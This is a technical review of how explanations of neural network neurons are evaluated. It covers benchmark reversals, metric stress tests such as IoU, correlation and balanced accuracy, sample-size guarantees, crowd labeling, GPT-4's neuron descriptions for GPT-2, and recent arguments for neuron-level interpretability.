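The method in the bottom row did no better than picking a random review with the desired label in the first study, but it did best of all in the second. LEACE, a newer method for erasing concepts, had an error of 0.65 on the symptom data, the only dataset on which Toker and colleagues tested it. That is about the same as the 0.67 for written edits and worse than every look-up method.

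They argue that tests with human edits measure how well a method mimics human editing, not causal effects. This goes too far, because a human edit does change the classifier's input, and a method that predicts the resulting output is right about something in the classifier's behavior. But a review can be rewritten in many ways to describe worse service, and the reversal shows that a method's rank can depend on which rewrite the benchmark uses.

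The two benchmarks differ in other ways that could explain the reversal. The synthetic texts are over 300 words long, so an editor has more to get right. In CEBaB everything else stays fixed during an edit, but in the synthetic data a change in gender can also alter education, and a language model making the edit has to predict how. GPT-4o also wrote the look-up candidates from the same kinds of template, which makes close matches easier to find. Toker and colleagues could separate some of these possible causes by changing one concept without recalculating the others.

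The advantage of the best look-up method also depends on the classifier. With DeBERTa, which was trained on the same task as the network that measures similarity, the method's error was 0.16, compared with 0.50 for written edits. With GPT-4o, which was not trained on the task, the errors were 0.48 and 0.58, respectively.

### Synthetic data with correct concept labels

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, object to CEBaB on different grounds. They list it among the ten datasets researchers use most for concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts and then use only those concepts to predict the answer. They consider its labels noisy, subjective and sometimes missing, and think correcting them serves no clear practical purpose.

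Their alternative includes pictures of cartoon robots. The experimenter sets the rule by which a robot's type depends on body parts such as antennae and feet. Because every concept label is known, they could give four models the right concepts or flawed ones and compare the results. The table shows accuracy in percent after they replaced predicted concepts with the concept labels wherever a model was uncertain.

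| Model | Right concepts | Incomplete concepts | Incomplete concepts, with labels from an image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, the standard design | 92.0 | 85.7 | 53.6 |
| ECBM | 91.0 | 84.3 | 72.9 |
| ProbCBM | 90.2 | 86.1 | 73.8 |
| CEM | 89.2 | 87.6 | 84.8 |

The standard design ranked first with the right concepts and last with machine-made labels, where corrections lowered its accuracy from 71.9%. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage, meaning that the model's predicted probability for a concept also carried other information about the image, which any correction erased. CEM did better partly because the procedure corrected only about 5% of its robots.

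This ranking covers models built to be explainable, so it can't confirm or overturn the ranking of explanation methods on CEBaB. It does show why it's a problem that CEBaB labels only four aspects. The incomplete concept set lacked four of the ten foot shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the standard model was right on 77% of robots whose foot shape was missing from the set, compared with 92% of the others. Restaurant reviews can likewise mention price, location or waiting time, which CEBaB doesn't label.

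### From predicted ratings to neurons

CEBaB tests whether a method predicts a change in the output, not whether it identifies what a neuron represents. The look-up baseline outperformed most methods that examine neurons, though it examines none itself. A correct claim that some neuron encodes bad service would not improve a method's score unless it was used to predict a change in the rating.

A second version of Wu and colleagues' proxy comes closer. They trained it to keep each aspect in its own small group of activations (192 numbers for BERT), so that swapping in those numbers from another review changes only that aspect. But because training put the information there, its location in the proxy is not evidence of where the original classifier keeps it.

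Edit pairs could directly test whether a neuron detects bad service. If it does, its activation should change when a worker edits the service but not when a worker edits the food. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) makes a similar comparison for computer code. To find neurons that respond to a Python `for` loop, Wilam generates one set of programs that contain the loop and another in which the word "for" appears in another role, such as in a comment. The rest of the code varies in the same way in both sets. Subtracting a neuron's average activation on the second set from its average on the first removes its response to the word itself. The two sets need to match only on average, so nobody has to rewrite individual texts.

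## Testing the scoring rules on neurons whose concept is known

Wilam's score, a difference between two averages, is one of many ways to score an explanation using a neuron's activations and a set of concept labels. The choice of formula can decide which explanation scores highest. Suppose a digit classifier has a neuron that is active on every 3 and on nothing else. If we score an explanation by the share of the neuron's active images that fit it, "the image shows a 3" gets a perfect score. But so does "the image shows a digit", which would get a perfect score for every neuron in the network.

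In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked whether each of 18 metrics gives correct explanations higher scores than wrong ones. Some of the metrics came from 19 earlier studies and others from standard statistics.

### Scores as functions of two lists

The NeuronEval framework expresses every metric as a function of two lists, one of the neuron's activations on the probing dataset and one of the concept's presence or probability in each input. Studies that look unrelated fit this framework. Some researchers ask people whether the images that most activate a neuron match its description, some compare activations with labels pixel by pixel, and the best-known test of neuron descriptions written by GPT-4 compares real activations with predicted ones.

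Several metrics need a yes-or-no activation, so the researcher counts the neuron as active on, say, the top 5% of inputs. Every input then falls into one of four groups:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Neuron inactive | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

These names treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron. An image that has the concept but leaves the neuron inactive is a false positive, because the explanation predicted activity that did not occur. With the letters standing for the number of inputs in each group,

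$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that have the concept. Precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and have the concept, divided by the number that do either. Balanced accuracy averages how often the explanation is right on active inputs and on inactive ones. Some papers treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept instead, which swaps the meanings of recall and precision, so readers need to check each paper's formula.

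Correlation uses the activations $a_i$ as they are, without a threshold:

$$\rho=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $c_i$ is the concept's value for input $i$, $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are averages, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are standard deviations. Doubling every activation or adding a constant to all of them leaves $\rho$ unchanged, but Hornischer and Leitgeb's reason strength depends on their scale.

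Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right explanation is "pet". The last column is not in their example but follows from the same counts.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
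| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. IoU and balanced accuracy both score "pet" highest, and this small example doesn't suggest that either is much less reliable than the other.

### Deleting labels and adding false ones

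Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two kinds of mistake into general tests. Both start with a neuron and its correct concept labels. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test wrongly labels random inputs as positive until the number of positive labels has doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A useful metric should give a lower score in both cases.

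They ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings, including image classifiers, networks trained to recognise features of birds, and the language model GPT-2. They also simulated ideal neurons that match their concept perfectly. After rescaling every metric to run from 0 to 1, they counted a fall of more than 0.001 as a success. A metric had to succeed on more than 90% of neurons in both tests, for both real and ideal neurons. The table shows results for real neurons.

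| Metric | Score fell after deleting half the labels | Score fell after doubling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference between averages | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

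Only the top five scoring rules passed. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting the averages. F1 combines precision and recall. It equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for counting the concept as present changes.

Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision fell for about half the neurons by chance. Plain accuracy did badly in both tests because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor have the concept, and these easy cases account for most of the score.

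One popular shortcut makes correlation fail. To save money, some researchers compute it on a small sample, half of which consists of the inputs that most excite the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. False labels can lower the score only if some of them land in the sample. For an ideal neuron whose concept has a base rate of 1%, about 1% of the other inputs get a false label, so the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs has one is

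$$1-0.99^{25}\approx 22\%$$

In the simulations, the score fell in 22.6% of cases. The shortcut would be safe if researchers weighted each sampled input to correct for its chance of being chosen.

Random labels are a crude substitute for real mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the labels of ImageNet classes with those of real broader or narrower classes. The same metrics passed. But the tests are biased in two of the eight settings, which used hidden neurons with no known concept. The researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as the correct one for these neurons, so IoU was almost certain to fall when the labels changed. IoU also passed the simulations, which do not have this bias.

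The tests also don't cover a mistake that matters for sentiment, choosing a concept that merely tends to occur with the right one. In the restaurant example where opinions of food and service match in 80% of reviews, a neuron that responds only to bad service has a correlation of 0.6 with bad food. The correct label, bad service, would score 1, but a researcher who had labelled only the food would see a fairly high score of 0.6 and have no score for service to compare it with.

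### How common concepts hide the fault

Most of the failures have one cause, which is that the metric works on common concepts but not on rare ones. A short calculation shows this for balanced accuracy. Take an ideal neuron whose concept has base rate $\gamma$, and double the labels. As shares of all inputs, the true positives are $\gamma$, the false positives are also $\gamma$, there are no false negatives, and the true negatives are $1-2\gamma$. So

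$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{1-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{\gamma}{2\gamma}=\frac12$$

Both scores were 1 before the change. The table gives the scores after it, along with those for correlation and for the difference between averages when the neuron's activation is always 0 or 1.

| | Base rate 50% (sentiment) | Base rate 10% (one digit) | Base rate 0.1% (one ImageNet class) |
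|---|---|---|---|
| Labels doubled: balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.9995 |
| Labels doubled: correlation | close to 0 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Labels doubled: IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the labels deleted: difference between averages | 0.67 | 0.947 | 0.9995 |
| Half the labels deleted: correlation | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Half the labels deleted: IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Balanced accuracy looks as good as IoU on balanced sentiment data because doubling the labels at a base rate of 50% labels every text. The test therefore only shows whether the metric can separate "negative" from "any text at all". At a base rate of 0.1%, doubling the labels makes an explanation wrong about half the inputs it covers but lowers its score by only 0.05%. A researcher who checked balanced accuracy on sentiment and then used it to explain neurons with rare concepts would accept explanations that are much too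 broad.

The results on real neurons follow the same pattern. Doubling the labels lowered balanced accuracy for every neuron in the two bird settings, where each concept appears in at least 5% of images. It did so for only 24% of the output neurons in an ImageNet classifier and about 10% of those in GPT-2.

For digits, a fall from 1 to 0.944 is easy to measure, but it can still be too small to put explanations in the right order. Suppose a neuron is active on all 3s and on a share $x$ of 8s. "Shows a 3 or an 8" has a higher balanced accuracy than "shows a 3" if

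$$x>\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is one ninth for digits. If the neuron is active on 15% of 8s, balanced accuracy is 0.952 for "a 3 or an 8" and 0.935 for "a 3", although the neuron ignores most 8s. IoU is 0.58 for the broader explanation and 0.87 for the narrower one, and it favours the broader one only when $x$ exceeds 41%, whatever the base rate. For two concepts with a base rate of 0.1% each, balanced accuracy would favour the broader explanation as soon as the neuron responded to about one in a thousand examples of the second concept.

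Missing labels are also a practical problem. In Hornischer and Leitgeb's sentiment experiment, most of the negative sentences lacked the label. When activations are small, reason strength behaves like the difference between averages, so it falls very little when a rare concept loses half its labels.

### Finding the right concept for an output neuron

A metric can pass both tests and still be poor at picking the right explanation from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested the metrics in ten settings on neurons whose concept is known, such as output neurons. They scored every possible pair of neuron and concept, ranked the pairs by score, and again used AUPRC, this time to measure whether the correct pairs came first. The AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every wrong one, and close to 0 for a random order.

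| Metric | Average of ten settings | ImageNet, 1,000 separate classes | ImageNet, broader classes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.9998 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 0.9998 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 0.9989 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 0.9989 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.9989 | 0.75 |
| Difference between averages | 0.70 | 0.9994 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.9989 | 0.08 |

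Correlation did best overall, probably in part because it keeps information that a threshold discards. Cosine similarity came close, but it has a flaw that did not show up in these settings. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the concept neurons in a bird classifier, its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results of all the other metrics stayed the same. Such a constant doesn't matter to the network, since the next layer can cancel it. Coordinates of a language model's residual stream often have averages far from zero, so cosine similarity would be a bad choice for them.

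The last two columns matter most for digit experiments. With 1,000 classes that never overlap, all the metrics in the table score almost perfectly, including recall. Recall's score drops sharply once the list contains broader classes, because "dog" and "animal" apply to all the images that activate a terrier neuron, just as "terrier" does. The difference between averages has the opposite weakness, because a dog neuron is about as active on terriers as on dogs in general.

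MNIST's ten digit classes also never overlap, so finding the right output neuron for each digit is almost no evidence that a metric is sound, even apart from how easy the task is. A better digit test would add overlapping concepts such as "even", "3 or 8" and "has a closed loop", and output neurons trained to recognise them. This would take little extra work, because most of these labels follow from the digit labels.

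Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too much on the ranking, since output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. All 18 metrics also test only whether a neuron encodes a concept, not whether the network uses that concept or can be steered with it.

### What a limited sample can guarantee

A researcher computes a score on a limited set of inputs, and a different set might favour a different concept. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how wrong the chosen concept can be. They noticed that explaining a neuron resembles machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a human concept that fits part of a network rather than a network that fits a human concept. This let them use a standard argument from learning theory.

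The argument assumes that the list of candidate concepts is finite and that the inputs are independent random samples. Let $m$ be the number of concepts and $n$ the number of inputs. For accuracy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept's measured score is within

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score, meaning the score it would get on all possible inputs. The proof allows each concept a probability of $\delta/m$ of missing by more than $r$, so the probability that any of them does is at most $\delta$. It follows that the concept with the highest measured score has a true score at most $2r$ below the best on the list. In the worst case, the sample overrates the winner by $r$ and underrates the best concept by $r$.

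For ten digits, 1,024 images and 95% confidence, $r$ is 0.054. With 20,000 candidate concepts it would be 0.081, only about 50% larger, because $r$ depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. A short list therefore helps only a little. Digits are easy mainly because each one is common and the right answer scores much higher than the others.

An ideal neuron for the digit 3 has an accuracy of 1 with the label "3" and 0.8 with any other digit. The formula guarantees the right choice once $2r$ is below this gap of 0.2, which takes 300 images. For an ideal neuron that detects one of 1,000 separate classes, each with a base rate of 0.1%, the gap is only 0.002, because most inputs belong to neither the right class nor a given wrong one. The guarantee then takes 5.3 million inputs. That figure is very pessimistic because the guarantee has to cover the worst case. With an ideal neuron,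 one image of the right class is enough to rule out every other label. A sample has a 95% chance of identifying the right label with about 23 images for the digit and about 3,000 for the rare class, which is still about 130 times as many.

Other metrics depend on the base rate more directly. AUROC is the chance that a neuron is more active on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it. Its margin of error is

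$$r_{\text{AUROC}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

which is twice the margin for accuracy at a base rate of 50%, 3.3 times at 10% and 32 times at 0.1%. Precision, which Yan and colleagues call recall, uses only the inputs that have the concept. In a sample of 10,000, that means about 1,000 inputs for a digit but only 10 for a concept at 0.1%.

In Yan and colleagues' simulations, accuracy approached its true value faster than any other metric they compared, for both common and rare concepts. Yet it failed both label tests. Both results arise because accuracy depends mostly on inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive, which makes it easy to estimate but uninformative. Correlation, the best metric in the earlier tests, has no formula for its error so far, but in Yan and colleagues' experiments the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

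Even with the guarantee, the best concept on the list may be a poor one. If a hidden neuron detects a stroke and the list contains only the ten digits, the guarantee ensures only that the chosen digit is nearly as good as the best digit.

Yan and colleagues also propose measuring how stable an explanation is. They draw 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing repeats, and find the best concept on each. They then report a set of concepts, starting with the one that was best most often and adding others until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50 image classifier, the most frequent concept was best in 79% of the runs on average with one popular explanation method and 67% with another. On a second network, ConvNeXt, the figures were 28% and 54%, so neither method was more stable on both networks.

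A second theorem gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other by a fixed margin, but neither condition is known to hold for hidden neurons. It also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same images. If those images are unrepresentative, most of the runs can give the same wrong answer.

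### Asking people for the labels

For most concepts, nobody has labelled the dataset in advance, so researchers often pay people online to judge explanations. They usually show them only the inputs that activate the neuron most, which is cheap but measures only recall. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) wanted to use people's judgements to measure correlation instead, which depends on every input. At their rates, having three people label 50,000 images for one explanation of one neuron would cost about $600.

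The raters also had an error rate of about 23%, measured against ImageNet's own labels for ten neurons. The first version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), found a rate of about 13% on five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards, so the rate seems to depend a good deal on which concepts and raters a study uses.

Errors do the most harm when the concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 images have a concept, a rater who is wrong 23% of the time will mark about 38 of them and about 11,500 others. Suppose the errors are random, at rate $\eta$. The correlation between an ideal neuron and one rater's labels is then

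$$(1-2\eta)\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{q(1-q)}},\qquad q=\gamma+\eta(1-2\gamma)$$

where $q$ is the share of images that the rater marks. With an error rate of 23%, a perfect explanation would score 0.54 at a base rate of 50%, 0.36 at 10% and 0.04 at 0.1%. Digits and sentiment come with labels that are far more accurate than this, but even with bad raters they would be the easy cases.

*Beyond Top Activations* combines two remedies. The researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which images have the concept. They showed raters more of the images likely to affect the correlation, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They also replaced majority votes with the probability that the concept is present, given the ratings. Suppose 5% of the images in question have the concept, raters are wrong 23% of the time, and two of three raters say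 the concept is present. A majority vote would count it as present, but the probability is only 15%. If all three say so, it is 66%.

Together, the two remedies cut the cost of judging 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. Using SigLIP instead of people to label the images gave an error only about 15% higher than the human study's.

The best explanation method in the study, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2 on neurons from two ImageNet classifiers. It used SigLIP to find its explanations, and SigLIP also helped interpret the ratings, which may have raised the method's scores. In the 2025 version, the method averaged 0.24 on one of the networks when SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities and 0.15 when every image started with the same probability, but it ranked first both times.

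A correlation of 0.2 is hard to interpret because the explanations may be poor, or the neurons may respond to mixtures that no short phrase describes. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, raise this problem for the directions that sparse autoencoders find, where an explanation's score reflects both the method that produced it and the unit it describes. Rater error could also account for part of the low score.

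## Explaining neurons when nobody knows the right answer

Nobody can look up whether an explanation of a language model's hidden neuron is right, because hidden neurons don't come with labels as the output neurons of a digit classifier do. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, has about 300,000 hidden neurons in its feed-forward layers. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of each. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions that had seemed most reliable.

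### How GPT-4 described and scored the neurons

GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, together with the activation on each token, and wrote a phrase such as "days of the week". To score the phrase, the OpenAI team gave GPT-4 only the phrase and had it guess the neuron's activations on ten passages, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. The team took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that the phrase accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity, and only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored that high.

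The shortcut of mixing top inputs with a few random ones failed in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, and the mix here included only five random passages. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". This error can lower the score only if a random passage contains "2001".

| What the description wrongly includes | Share of inputs | Chance that five random inputs include it |
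|---|---|---|
| One of two sentiments | 50% | 97% |
| One of ten digits | 10% | 41% |
| A word found in one passage per thousand | 0.1% | 0.5% |

On sentiment data, this scoring scheme would catch nearly all such mistakes, but on the rare word it would miss 199 out of 200.

### Does the neuron fire on all and only the texts described?

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one. If the description is correct, the neuron should fire on all of them. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for other words that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

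On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and only 50% of the examples that made it fire fit the description. The combined F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. So the descriptions contain real information but are wrong far too often to rely on. Within this sample, GPT-4's own scores did not predict which descriptions were better (their correlation with F1 was −0.1), though all the scores were already between 0.8 and 1.

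The test counts any activation above zero as firing, which is strict. A higher threshold would probably raise the 50% figure, because descriptions tend to fit strong activations best. But it could only lower the 64% figure, because some examples that now count as hits would become misses.

One neuron had the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations were about as high for large changes as for small ones, so it seems to respond to any mention of a change's size. Of 100 descriptions with errors of this type, at least six failed on opposites.

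The neuron for days of the week also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed days of the week that did not follow "on". A description that mentioned the preposition would have been more accurate in both cases. In most of the errors, though, the neuron fired on a coherent concept unrelated to its description, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

### Do the neurons affect predictions about the concept?

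In the second test, Huang and colleagues used prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The capital of Canada is". They replaced neurons' activations with those from a prompt about another country, and the swap succeeded only if the model then named that country's capital. They wrote two tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and tested 256 pairs of prompts per task. About 27% of GPT-4's descriptions concerned one of these concepts.

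They chose the neurons to swap in three ways and varied the share of a layer swapped from 1% to 100%. Neurons that GPT-4's descriptions had linked most confidently to the concept did about as well as random neurons, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test prompts did far better than either group. Swapping all the neurons had an effect on every task, so the test could give a positive result.

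The researchers chose the third group using the test prompts, which gave it an advantage. The tie with random neurons is the more damaging result, because the descriptions would be almost no help to someone trying to edit the model's knowledge of places.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. This does not show that single neurons play no role, because a swap counted only if it changed the model's answer completely. A neuron that supplied 2% of the signal would score zero. A copy of the same information elsewhere in the model could also have hidden a neuron's role.

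### Vague descriptions and narrow datasets

With digits, a researcher picks from ten labels, and everyone agrees on what "shows a 3" means. GPT-4 can describe a neuron in any words it likes, and more than 30% of its descriptions contain "related to". One reads "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron ignores pasta, it is unclear whether that description is wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English. Yan and colleagues' statistical guarantee doesn't cover open-ended descriptions because it requires a finite list of candidates.

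A narrow dataset can also hide other things a neuron responds to. MNIST contains only digits, so a polysemantic neuron that responds to 3s and to bicycle wheels would look as if it detected only 3s. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, explained the same image network using different labelled datasets and found that the choice of dataset greatly affected the explanations. They recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. The standard test set is suitable for a digit classifier, but film reviews are a tiny and unusual sample of what a language model trained on much of the web has seen. A neuron that tracks praise in reviews may respond to something else in computer code.

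Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, tested descriptions on images from outside the probing dataset. They gave each description to an image generator and measured how often the resulting images activated the neuron above the level that only 1% of ordinary images reach. For one neuron, images of a "curly dense coat" exceeded that level 98% of the time, but images generated from another description of the same neuron exceeded it only 26% of the time. Both descriptions had come from images that strongly activated the neuron.

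In a ResNet-50 image classifier, descriptions from earlier methods passed this test 45% to 58% of the time. Chance would give 1%, but roughly half of the new images still failed to excite the neuron strongly. Ji and colleagues' own method reached 86%. Part of that lead comes from discarding descriptions with below-average results before averaging. Without this step, the figure was 73%. They had also set aside neurons with no clear preference.

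The test covers only half of what Huang and colleagues measured, so the description "Dalmatian" would pass for a neuron that responds to all dogs. The image generator can also fail. Every method did worse on a network trained on satellite photographs, and the generated images looked quite unlike real aerial views.

### Neurons that respond to something missing

Descriptions of a neuron usually come from the inputs that activate it most, which can't show what turns it off. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron from a positive connection to a detector for one concept and a negative connection to a detector for another, so that the neuron fires when the first concept is present and the second is not.

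To see whether this happens in practice, they took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a late layer of three image classifiers. They pasted a small patch into a corner of each image and measured the average activation again.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch from the images that activate the neuron most | Patch from the images that activate it least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
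| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, a patch chosen for low activation lowered the activation by 68%, compared with 10% for a random patch. Random patches are a good control because they disturb the image in a similar way. Some of the suppressing patches also made sense to people. One neuron that helped to recognise Border Collies responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another dog breed.

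An older method describes neurons with logical formulas that can include "not". When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that these formulas negate, the neurons' activation fell no further than it did with random patches. A "not" in a formula means that the neuron is rarely active when the concept is present, which an observational test can establish, but the concept doesn't necessarily suppress the neuron.

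Missing concepts can also hide a bias. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on images of skin lesions in which every benign case had a coloured patch next to it. Penalising the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, a standard remedy, raised accuracy on images without patches from 51% to 77%. But when only the malignant cases had patches, the network recognised just 17% of them, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising it for using either the presence or the absence of a patch raised this to 43%. Accuracy on images without patches rose to 81%, as high as for a network trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues consider the bias removed, but the 43% suggests that some of it remained.

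A hidden neuron that fires unless the image contains a closed loop would be evidence for 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. A researcher could test this by drawing a loop on one of those digits and checking whether the neuron stops firing. Digit data are better suited to finding such neurons than sentiment data with only two classes.

### Why many researchers gave up on single neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Its best-known example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions. If so, each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts, and researchers need a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool to separate them.

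*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives further evidence from AlexNet, a 2012 image network. It reports that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons captured less of what the network does than explanations based on principal components, and were harder for people to understand. The sentiment directions in GPT-2 and Pythia also fit this view, since they put weight on many coordinates.

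### The case for going back to neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers compared sparse autoencoder features with the wrong values. A feed-forward layer computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output, and the earlier comparisons used coordinates of that mixed output. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, they needed about 100 times fewer units to account for the model's behaviour. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with the autoencoder features.

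They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". Let $L(S)$ be the model's average lead for the right verb over the wrong one when only the neurons in the set $S$ keep their own activations and all others stay at their means. The share of the behaviour that $S$ preserves is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{L(S)-L(\varnothing)}{L(\text{all})-L(\varnothing)}$$

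where $\varnothing$ is the empty set. About 200 neurons gave a value close to 1, and fixing those 200 at their means removed almost the whole lead. This is good evidence that the model uses them. But the sentences followed a few templates, and the means preserve everything that the sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons only had to carry the difference between singular and plural.

Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

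One neuron's description is the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Scaling this neuron's activation alone to between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with such a large effect in GPT-2 XL, but their test was harder. Their inserted value had to produce one particular new answer, while Arora and colleagues only had to stop the model from taking the last step. The models also differ in size and design, and Arora and colleagues looked for the neuron with the largest contribution instead of starting from a description.

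Cammarata started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically, which rated about 1.7% of them as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes much of the earlier difficulty in interpreting neurons to weak tools and to design faults in networks such as InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a version with a better design and the same size and training data.

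Cammarata also suggests that neurons that seem to do several things may have started with one job and grown offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The account is plausible where researchers can watch that growth happen. Without such a record, it is too easy to apply, because a person who looks long enough can connect almost any two concepts. The same problem affects the estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job.

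In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons in a newer model. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. These results are much better than those of GPT-4's descriptions in 2023, but random text is an easy comparison. The description "small or minor changes" would probably pass this test too, because few random passages mention large changes. A stricter test would use opposites and other near misses.

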